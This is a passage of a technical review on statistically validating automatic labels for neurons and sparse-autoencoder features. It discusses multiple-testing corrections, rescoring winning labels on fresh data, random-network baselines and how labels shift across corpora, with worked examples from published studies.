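Word A, for example, has a corrected p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Among 33 million pairs with no real associations, about 650 would have a p-value at least this small. Finding only 650 such pairs would therefore give no reason to believe any of them, but if there were 13,000, chance would account for only about 5%, and the procedure would accept them all at a q of 0.05. So word A, which fails Bonferroni, passes here if about 13,000 pairs, fewer than one for every two features, have evidence at least as strong.

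The procedure's guarantee requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence. Feature labels may meet neither condition, since "dog" and "puppy" often apply to the same texts while "noun" and "verb" rarely apply to the same token. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the guarantee holds for any dependence if the analyst divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. With 33 million tests, this sum is about 17.9, so a q of 0.05 becomes 0.0028. Word A would then need about 233,000 pairs with evidence as strong as its own.

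The FDR is an average over the whole list and may not hold for part of it. If a catalogue has 30,000 labels and 1,500 are false, a researcher who searches it for "deception" might find 20 features whose labels are all false. Easy findings make this worse, because thousands of features that respond to a single word will pass any test, and at an FDR of 5% every 19 of them allow another false label. Anyone building a monitor on one feature should therefore control the FWER among the candidate features, or retest the chosen one on new data.

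### The winner's score is too high

A program that picks the best-scoring label tends to pick one whose score in the sample was raised by chance, so that score overestimates how well the label will do on new data. Correcting the p-values does not remove this overestimate.

Suppose a program tests 1,000 labels for a feature on 50 excerpts, and the feature fires in half of the excerpts. None of the labels is related to the feature, so each gets 25 excerpts right on average. If the labels' errors are independent, the best label will get about 36 right on average, an accuracy of 0.73. The same label will get about 25 right on 50 new excerpts.

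The inflation is smaller when all the candidate labels are reasonably accurate. If an explainer writes ten labels that each have a true accuracy of 0.75, the highest score will be about 0.84 on 50 excerpts and 0.78 on 500. Labels for the same feature tend to be wrong on the same excerpts, which reduces the inflation further.

Scoring the top label again on fresh data removes the bias from selecting it, provided that the data come from different documents and nobody uses the new scores to choose another label. Rescoring can't identify a better label that was rejected in the first round.

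Testing only each feature's winning label on fresh data also reduces the number of tests from 33 million to 32,768, which lowers the G² needed to pass from 36.5 to 23.1. But if the analyst gets the fresh data by splitting the corpus in half, each word's G² also halves, so a word would need a G² of about 46 in the full corpus to pass. Splitting a fixed corpus therefore gives an unbiased score but misses some real findings. Recording activations on more text is usually better.

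### Confirming labels on new images

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) kept the search for labels separate from the test. They studied 64 neurons in a network that recognises scenes such as kitchens and highways. For each neuron, they compared images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum with images that activated it to at most 20%. A program then searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia classes for the label, or pair of labels, that best separated the two groups.

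The labels chosen by the search classified more than 96% of the images correctly for every active neuron. The researchers then downloaded up to 200 new images per label from Google and tested each label on 80% of them. "Plank, casserole" had scored 0.998 in the search, but fewer than 4% of its new images activated its neuron. "Cross walk" had scored 0.994, and 89% of its new images activated its neuron. Some of the drop may come from differences between Google's images and the original collection, but the search scores did not predict it.

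Dalal and colleagues confirmed 20 labels, requiring that at least 80% of a label's new images activate the neuron. On the 20% of images not used for confirmation, they compared each neuron's activations for its own label and for other labels with the Mann–Whitney (Wilcoxon rank-sum) test. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the threshold to 0.0025, and 17 still pass.

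In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) repeated the procedure with another network and image collection. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 passed the Mann–Whitney test at 0.05. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0016, 26 pass.

Most of the confirmed labels are unlikely to be due to chance, but many are not very informative. In the first study, the neuron labelled "central reservation" fired on 97.5% of the test images for its label and 85% of the images for other labels, with a p-value below 0.00001. In the second study, a neuron fired on 97.5% of the new images for "cars" but failed the significance test because it also fired on most other images. Six neurons in that study have the same label, "snowy mountain".

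Dalal and colleagues also describe their threshold incorrectly. They report that 43 of 47 crosswalk images activated the neuron at 8.72 or more, which would make the average activation at least 7.98, but they give the average as 4.17. The percentages may instead count images that activated the neuron at all, which would be a much easier standard.

### Testing every neuron against every concept

Another approach is to test all the pairs on the same data and correct the p-value for the search. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) did this for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept. The tables described emergency department visits, and the concepts were diagnosis codes such as "transport accidents".

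They used two measures, both based on mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about a diagnosis. For neuron i and concept j, let p be the share of all neurons whose mutual information with j is at least as high as that of i. The surprisal is −ln p, which is highest for the neuron most closely associated with the concept. The selectivity s is the neuron's surprisal for this concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all C concepts. If neurons and concepts have no particular connections, the probability of a selectivity of s or more is

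(1 − s)^(C − 1).

Knauer and Rodner computed two measures for every pair of neuron and concept. To correct for this many tests, they multiplied the smaller of the two p-values by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons and C is the number of concepts. For each of four prediction tasks, they reported the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity. Two of the four pairs were significant, with corrected p-values of 0.000002 and 0.006. The other two had p-values of 0.89 and 1.

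After the correction, the first measure can never give a significant result. Since p is a share of N neurons, it is at least 1/N, so multiplying it by 2NC gives at least 2C, which is always above 1. One of the two pairs that failed had the highest possible surprisal. The authors acknowledge that selectivity alone effectively decides the result, and that their formula treats the concepts as independent, although some diagnosis codes are subdivisions of others.

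*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) replaced the formulas with a permutation test. Each shuffle reassigns complete sets of diagnoses among hospital visits, so any visit coded as cardiogenic shock is still also coded as shock. The paper corrects for the search with the max-statistic method, which records the highest score of any feature-concept pair in each shuffle. A real pair is significant at 0.05 if its score exceeds the shuffle's highest score in at least 95% of shuffles.

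This method suits feature labels. A thousand shuffles are enough to estimate the distribution of the highest score, while testing our 33 million pairs one at a time against the Bonferroni threshold would take at least 655 million. The method also accounts for dependence between the tests, so it can be less strict than Bonferroni.

Fewer than 1% of TabPFN's neurons were significantly salient and selective. Even this figure may be slightly too high, because the shuffles treat visits as interchangeable, although the original training data contained about two visits per patient. The shuffles correct only the p-values of the best pairs, so the scores of those pairs are still inflated.

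### Knockoffs

Many features can be associated with the same concept because they are associated with one another. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used Model-X knockoffs to look for features that add information about whether a film review is positive or negative. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, generated without using the sentiment labels. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the original features. A feature that adds no information beyond the other features should therefore be no more useful than its knockoff.

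The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and the features came from an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features, because the method needs more sentences than features, and generated a knockoff for each. A logistic regression then predicted the sentiment from all 1,024 inputs, with a penalty that favours small or zero weights. Each feature's statistic is

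W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.

An uninformative feature is as likely to have a W of −0.2 as one of 0.2. The number of features at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many uninformative features are at or above t. The version called knockoff+ chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

With q at 0.1, t was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features, so at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

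Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". The second claim does not follow, because an FDR procedure limits the share of false discoveries but not how many real ones it misses. If two features both respond to praise, the regression may give all the weight to one, or split it so that neither is selected. A test about sentiment would also rightly leave out a feature that responds perfectly to plural nouns, even though that feature isn't noise.

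The study's figures weakly suggest that the method missed some informative features. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. Uninformative features should split about evenly between positive and negative, so the surplus of positives suggests that roughly 150 features were informative. The method selected 129 features, and at an FDR of 10% we would expect about 116 of them to be informative. The difference between 150 and 116 could be due to chance.

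The 10% guarantee is also uncertain. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero, so the knockoffs may not behave like real uninformative features. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative statistics as misleading, although an uninformative feature is as likely to have a negative statistic as a positive one.

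### E-values from switching features off

An e-value is a test result that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, a payout of $20 or more has a probability of at most 1 in 20, so rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value is 20 or more is a valid test at the 0.05 level.

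A researcher can keep betting the winnings as new data arrive and stop at any time, whereas stopping as soon as an ordinary p-value looks good produces too many false positives. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out that this freedom to stop covers repeated looks at one hypothesis but not a search through many. For such a search, researchers use e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts m e-values from largest to smallest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which the kth e-value is at least m/(kα). *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) explains that e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests.

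In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera (2026) built e-values from pairs of runs, one normal and one with a feature ablated (switched off). The null hypothesis is that the model does not need the feature for the task. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten repetitions. Khera then tested 89 candidate features of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, with an FDR of 5%. The procedure made six discoveries, which required e-values of at least about 297 each; a single discovery would have required 1,780. Five of the six features have published interpretations that fit the task.

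Knockoffs from a normal distribution found none on the same data. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds predictive information, while Khera's method tests whether removing it hurts the model, so this result does not show that e-values are more sensitive in general. The knockoff+ rule also can't select fewer than 20 features at an FDR of 5%, because its numerator is always at least 1. If Khera used that rule, the knockoff test would have missed a group of six features even if it had ranked them perfectly.

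A feature associated with a concept may have little effect on a model's output, which matters to anyone who wants to use the feature to change the model's behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features for eleven tasks on 7,063 prompts, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure within each task, and measured the features' effects on 1,755 other prompts. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", one model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

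Guo and colleagues picked that example after seeing the results, but the general pattern was similar. They compared two ways of predicting whether an ablation would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes, had the right sign in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from the statistical association. The association figure is low partly because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong, and the association measure ignored every token except the last. Even so, an FDR of 5% for associations does not mean that 95% of the features will affect the answer in the direction their association predicts.

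### When labelled features are the data

Social scientists have begun to use SAE features to find out what distinguishes one group of texts from another. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method called HypotheSAEs, which turns labels into hypotheses such as "headlines that ask the reader a question get fewer clicks". It has three steps:

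1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the texts.
2. Use a regression to select the features that best predict the outcome, such as clicks.
3. Have a language model write three labels for each selected feature, and keep the one that agrees best with the feature on 200 texts.

The researchers then tested the labels on held-out texts. A language model recorded which labels applied to each text, and a regression estimated how well each label predicted the outcome when the other labels were included. With 20 labels per dataset, the Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold was 0.0025. Of the 60 labels for news headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches, 45 passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three competing methods.

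This design deals with both problems. The search through the features uses separate data, so the correction for multiple testing only has to cover 20 tests per dataset. The held-out test uses the label instead of the feature's activations, so a label that misdescribes its feature can't pass just because the feature is predictive.

Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power a label can lose. Let S be the difference between the average outcome when a feature fires and when it doesn't, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. If the feature and the label are both rare, the label's own difference is at least about

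S − (1 − the lower of precision and recall).

If S is 0.3 and both precision and recall are 0.9, the label's difference is at least about 0.2. If either precision or recall is 0.7 or less, the formula gives no useful lower bound.

The correction covers each dataset separately, so the chance of at least one false finding across the three could be as high as 15%. Speeches by the same politician are not independent, and if the regression treats them as independent, the p-values for Congress will be too small.

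Holding data back is harder in a small study. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, reanalysed an experiment with only 1,033 written answers. Participants saw a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police, and explained why they thought the person had joined. The experiment varied whether the tweet suggested its author had read an article on the subject before or after joining. Carlson recorded which of 12,005 SAE features fired on each answer and tested each one for a difference between the two groups.

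Carlson estimated how large the biggest differences would be by chance, instead of splitting the data. The program repeatedly gives the answers random weights, recalculates all 12,005 statistics around their averages and records the highest. Like the max-statistic method, this accounts for correlations between features. Two features passed at an FWER of 5%. For each, the share of answers it fired on differed by about 13 percentage points between the two groups. Judging by the published test statistics, a plain Bonferroni correction would have given the same two features.

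Carlson then relaxed the standard to the 5-FWER, which limits the chance of five or more false discoveries to 5%. This gave 11 discoveries. Up to four of them could be false without breaking the guarantee, and the method does not identify which ones.

The guarantee also applies to the features, not to their labels. One of the 11 has the label "partial or incomplete reading of an article", which leads Carlson to suggest that participants in one group saw the tweet's author as ignorant. The test supports the claim that the feature fires more often in that group, but Carlson's interpretation depends entirely on the label. Neuronpedia's labels for the two strongest features mention only references to articles and reports. Carlson's own label for one of them, which a language model wrote from the answers in this experiment, is "articles linking police defunding to increased violent crime". HypotheSAEs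 would have tested such a label on answers not used to write it.

### Does exploratory labelling need correction?

One could object that automatic labels are only suggestions, so there is no need to correct for how many are made. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues more generally that a family-wise error rate describes a joint claim about several hypotheses. On this view, a researcher who reports only individual conclusions makes no such claim, so the error rate of each conclusion is still 5%, however many other tests the researcher ran.

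Judging each test by its own error rate may be reasonable for a hypothesis stated in advance, but not for a label chosen because it scored better than many others. The claim that "plural nouns" describes a feature better than 999 other concepts is a claim about all 1,000, so the relevant error rate is the one for the whole search. A searchable catalogue creates the same problem on a larger scale, because its users see the features that match their search but not the millions of pairs of features and concepts that the program rejected.

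The objection is stronger when the labels really do serve as suggestions. If every user tests a label on new data before relying on it, the first search doesn't need a strict threshold, which would only discard good ideas. Movva and colleagues work this way. Their regression selects features without a significance test, and they correct only for the 20 labels that reach the final stage. But the published catalogues don't require users to test labels, and a label looks the same whether or not anyone has tested it.

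Correction also rejects fewer good labels than one might expect, because evidence for a good label accumulates quickly. In our first example, plural nouns made up 8% of all tokens. If a feature has fired only 20 times, in 20 different documents, five plural nouns among those tokens are enough to pass a single test at 0.05. Passing the Bonferroni threshold for 33 million pairs requires 13. A feature with 80% of its firings on plural nouns would reach 13 in about 97% of such samples.

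## What labels come out of a network that has learned nothing?

Even a network with random weights can have features whose labels score well. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't remove these labels, because their fit isn't due to chance.

Suppose a feature in such a network fires on all 200 occurrences of "record" in a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 tokens and nowhere else. Its G² is about 3,800. Dividing by 10.5, our earlier correction for a strongly clustered word, leaves about 360, which is still well above the Bonferroni threshold of 36.5 for 33 million pairs of features and concepts. The label "the word record" also has perfect precision and recall. This evidence is sound, but it only shows that the feature and the word are associated. To find out whether training produced such an association, we have to compare a trained network with an untrained one.

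### Choosing a null model

A null model is a version of the data or the network built to lack the claimed association. The null models in the table remove different things. An embedding is the list of numbers a network first uses to represent a token.

| Null model | What it removes | What a higher score for the real network would show |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels shuffled among documents | Any link between feature and concept | The feature and the concept are associated |
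| Fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding | Any consistent representation of a token | The score depends on the words in the text |
| New random weights everywhere | Everything learned except the general scale of the weights | Training contributed to the score |
| New random weights everywhere except the embeddings | Everything learned in the layers after the embeddings | Training those layers contributed to the score |
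| The network's own weights from before training | Everything learned, including changes of scale | The score rose from its actual starting point |

Keeping the trained embeddings can make a large difference. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a network with random layers could still have a feature for a group of related words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists further options, including partly trained networks and random rotations of a layer's activations. A rotation needs very little computation and suits neurons because it compares them with arbitrary directions in the same layer. It helps little with SAE features because an SAE trained on the rotated activations could learn the same features in rotated form.

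### Five versions of Pythia

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used all the null models in the table except shuffled labels. They studied Pythia language models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each size: the trained model, three with random weights, and a control in which the trained model received new noise every time a token occurred.

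The researchers trained SAEs on several layers of each version, using 100 million tokens, and drew 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and judged them by fuzzing, the test with marked words. The score was the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection results were similar. The control shows that the procedure doesn't give high scores to everything, but a high average score did not indicate that the network had been trained.

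Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern. On the one-billion-parameter model, the researchers also tried an SAE with very few features, which reconstructed the activations much worse. Its labels scored about the same as those from the other SAEs.

A sample of 100 features can't rule out small differences. The paper describes in detail 16 features from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, and their scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11. If that is typical, a difference of less than about 0.03 between two averages would be hard to tell from chance.

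### Features that respond to one token

Heap and colleagues expected random networks to have simpler features, and checked this with token entropy. For each feature, they took the excerpts with the strongest activations and calculated p(v), the share of the total activation that fell on each distinct token v. The entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v).

It is zero if the feature fires on only one token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. The paper's values for individual features are all below 1, so the researchers presumably rescaled them.

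Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise this way, because most features responded to one or a few tokens. Entropy was consistently high in the control because its features fired on unrelated tokens.

The table shows six features of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The random ones come from the version that kept its trained embeddings.

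| Network | Label, shortened | Where the feature fires | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | "record" as a document or achievement | "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random | Body parts or objects held in the hand | "hand" | 0.030 | 0.917 |
| Random | The token "ol" as part of a word | "undaunted", "vaunted", "headhunted" | 0.025 | 0.926 |
| Trained | Numbers used as identifiers | Street numbers | 0.414 | 0.957 |
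| Trained | Parts of surnames | "Dunham", "Jolie" | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Trained | Fragments of words | "Procter & Gamble" | 0.423 | 0.713 |

Two of the random network's labels are wrong despite their high scores. The "hand" feature's label refers to body parts, but three of its five published examples contain the phrase "on the other hand". The judge could still find the right excerpts by looking for the word "hand". The third feature's label mentions the letters "ol", which don't occur in any of the words the feature fires on. That label also mentions the ends of words, which may have been enough for the judge to find the right excerpts.

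The "Procter & Gamble" feature has the opposite problem. Its pattern is easy for a person to see, but the explainer missed it, and the label scored only 0.713. This helps explain why the averages were so similar. Random networks mostly have simple features that are easy to label, while trained networks also have complex features that explainers often describe badly.

Individual features are more informative than the averages. In the random networks, scores tended to fall as entropy rose. The trained network also had features with both high entropy and high scores, such as the one for parts of surnames. These features are the study's best evidence of learning. A label's score therefore means more when compared with the scores of random-network features of similar entropy.

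Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness. A feature that fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers would have an entropy of zero, even though separating the two senses of the word takes some learning. The measure also uses only the strongest activations, so it can miss weaker responses to other words.

### Why do random networks have such features?

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, and tested both on small artificial examples.

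**Random layers may preserve structure that is already in the text.** Any one word is rare, so we can describe a token by a long list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Suppose its embedding is x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are directions and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE has the same chance of finding it. The nonlinear steps between layers complicate this argument. In a small example with three underlying features, the structure was still visible after the data passed through a random network with one such step.

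**Random layers may also make data look sparser than it was.** The researchers passed data built from sparse features and pure noise through a small random network. At the same accuracy, SAEs could describe the structured inputs with far fewer active features than the noise. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs. Word embeddings from GloVe, an older method for representing words as numbers, also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

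The experiments don't show which effect matters more in a full-sized model. A comparison with chess gives the first some support. Heap and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. A rare token in text often has a meaning of its own, but a useful chess concept, such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, isn't necessarily rare. Chess input therefore contains less ready-made structure for a random network to pass on.

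The difference between trained and random networks is also clearer in small language models. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one. Their random network also had many single-token features, for words such as "span" and "nature", but the researchers could make little sense of its other features. The two studies therefore agree on what random networks contain, and their main disagreement is over whether an average score can distinguish those networks from trained ones.

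### Four ways for an explanation to fail

The dead salmon's apparent brain activity was a product of uncorrected tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the mistake with BERT, an early transformer, using random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over each sentence and tested whether they correlated with the review being positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, as one would expect from so many tests. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment with some success, which is harder to dismiss. The words of a review carry information about its sentiment, and random layers presumably preserve some of it.

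The paper distinguishes four failures that researchers often lump together:

- *Estimation error* is error due to a limited sample, a random seed or an uncorrected search.
- *Misspecification* means that even the best available explanation fits badly, as when no short phrase describes a feature.
- *Non-identifiability* means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as when two labels apply to exactly the same inputs in the probing corpus.
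- *Mismatch between measurement and claim* occurs when, for example, a probe can read a concept from a network's activations and the researcher reports that the network computes the concept.

The main problem with labels on random networks is a mismatch between what the scores measure and how readers may interpret them. Detection and fuzzing measure how well a label agrees with some inputs, but readers may take a high score as evidence that the network has learned the concept. The random BERT case also involves estimation error.

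The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem. Better uncertainty estimates can't solve it alone, and the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

### Testing a result against random networks

To address the mismatch, the paper proposes a version of the permutation test that uses random networks instead of shuffled documents. The researcher runs the whole method on the trained network and on each random one, and the p-value depends on how many random networks score at least as high as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a test at 0.05.

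The researchers tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each.

On 1,000 film-review sentences, sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the 100 random networks. If the threshold was 0.05, at least five of those networks matched the trained one at each layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage did grow in the later layers.

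Probes that identified parts of speech in 500 sentences were most accurate in the middle layers. Only in those layers were they more accurate than probes on the random networks, and that margin was much smaller than their margin over always choosing the most common answer.

Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations as it processed their names. The random versions of the model had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the end of the network, their advantage was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but most of what the probes found was already in the embeddings.

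Applying this test to labels takes a lot of computing time, because every random network needs its own SAE and set of labels. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one graphics processor for each version of their largest model, so 20 random versions would take about 1,400 hours. Twenty random versions of their smallest model would take about 20 hours. The test also gives a p-value only for a whole collection of labels, because a particular feature of the trained network has no counterpart in the random one.

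### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Random networks show how much of a label's score depends on training the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much depends on training the SAE. They kept the language model, Gemma 2 2B, as it was and restricted what the SAE could learn in three ways:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the features' directions stay at their random starting values.
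- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine each feature's activation stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

GPT-4o mini described 200 randomly chosen features of each SAE, then judged 50 activating and 50 inactive excerpts per feature. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for one with a soft-frozen decoder. The paper concludes that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

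This comparison is weaker than it looks because a label describes when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder still learns freely when only the decoder is frozen. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a lot. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that value, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test of labels, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. The ordinary SAE's labels seem to depend heavily on what its encoder learned, although random encoder weights do produce some features that are easy to label.

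The baselines also came close on two other measures. In sparse probing, which tests how well single features identify concepts such as sentiment, the ordinary SAE scored 0.72 and the best baseline 0.69. In causal editing, which tests whether changing features alters one fact without disturbing others, the ordinary SAE scored 0.72 and the best baseline 0.73. But the best baseline had a frozen decoder for probing and a soft-frozen decoder for editing, so no single baseline matched the ordinary SAE on everything. Across several models and layers, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two measures, even with only three training runs per SAE.

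Korznikov and colleagues have more direct evidence from artificial data, where they knew all 3,200 true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and say explicitly that it is not a verdict against SAEs.

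### Do the same features come back?

Training an SAE several times from different random starting points is another way to distinguish trained networks from random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%).

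When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable. Labels for the random network could still get high detection scores, so measuring stability showed a difference between the random and trained networks that the scores would not have shown.

Single-token features don't recur, even though a random network represents each token consistently. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 features, so different SAEs may have grouped the tokens differently.

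Even in the trained network, the labels of stable and unstable features differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with an accuracy of 0.88.

Stability is a limited test. It depends on the type of SAE, and the most stable type in the study reconstructed the activations less well than most of the others. Unstable features aren't necessarily noise, because together those of one SAE covered much the same region of activation space as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often find the same region but divide it up differently. If so, the label of an unstable feature may describe one arbitrary division among many.

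### Is a label on a random network false?

Heap and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. A random network still preserves or amplifies the structure of its input, and an SAE may describe this simple computation faithfully.

The objection is correct for many labels. The label "the word record" describes its feature accurately whether or not the network has been trained. Someone who only wants to know which texts activate a feature doesn't need a random network for comparison. However, the objection doesn't justify a label such as "body parts", which misdescribes the texts that activate its feature.

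A high label score alone doesn't show that a network has learned a concept. The trained Pythia model has a feature for the word "black", with a score of 0.993 and an entropy of 0.096, but this is no better evidence of learning than the random network's feature for "record". A researcher who claims that a network has learned a concept should show that its label scores higher than labels from random networks. If the claim concerns later layers, those random networks should preferably keep the trained embeddings.

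A feature that fails this comparison may still be important. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly notes that the layers that failed to beat the random networks on parts of speech still contain part-of-speech information, much of which comes directly from the tokens. A trained network may rely heavily on its feature for "record" even though a random network has one just like it. Finding out whether it does requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

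## Does a label survive a change of corpus?

Even when a feature clearly reflects training, its label may be right only for the text on which someone observed the feature. For example, a feature labelled "football" on sports news might respond to any contest, including elections and takeover bids. More excerpts from the same sports pages would not reveal this.

A feature may get a different label if researchers record its activations on a different probing corpus. An SAE also learns its features from a training corpus, so an SAE trained on a different corpus may not have that feature.

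*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which treats explanations as statistical estimates, counts differences between datasets as estimation error. That is right if the datasets are samples of the same kind of input. But the paper's proposed framework defines what is being explained as a network together with a distribution of inputs. On that view, a label based on news and a label based on court records describe different things, and both can be correct.

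### One neuron, four datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a single dataset can mislead people about what a neuron represents. For individual neurons in the language model BERT, they collected the sentences from each of four datasets that activated the neuron most strongly, and had annotators look for patterns. The top sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but those from another dataset had a different one. Annotators found about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron on average. The patterns for combinations of neurons also differed between datasets.

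One of three explanations the researchers considered is that ordinary datasets cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds most strongly to something a dataset lacks, the top of the list contains whichever sentences in the dataset activate it most.

Another, geometric explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, even if the direction represents nothing in particular. Suppose a neuron's ten top sentences are about album releases in an encyclopedia and about people leaving rooms in a collection of novels. The labels "music" and "departures" would each fit their ten sentences but describe little of the rest of the neuron's range.

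Annotators may also see patterns where there are none, since any ten sentences are likely to have something in common.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which a direction tracks across all text, from concepts it tracks only within one dataset, and they recommend testing on several datasets. Their study leaves open how far this dependence on the dataset extends to SAE features, which are meant to mix fewer concepts than neurons do. The study also relied on the strongest activations, which can mislead even within one corpus.

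### Two image collections

Image networks show the same effect. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied *Network Dissection* to a network that recognises scenes, using two image collections with concept labels, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both are part of Broden, the collection the method normally uses.

Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from ADE20k and Pascal. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal, and neuron 257 was labeled "tent" on one and "bus" on the other. Other neurons received the same label from both, or closely related ones such as "plant" and "potted plant".

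Perhaps these neurons respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this, and the concept from the other collection usually scored below 0.04, the method's threshold for a detector. But this check is weak when a concept is rare. A neuron's mask covers 0.5% of all image locations. If horses covered 0.01% of the locations in a collection, the overlap score (IoU) for "horse" could not exceed 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, even if the neuron fired on every horse. Some concepts are much rarer in one collection than in another. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

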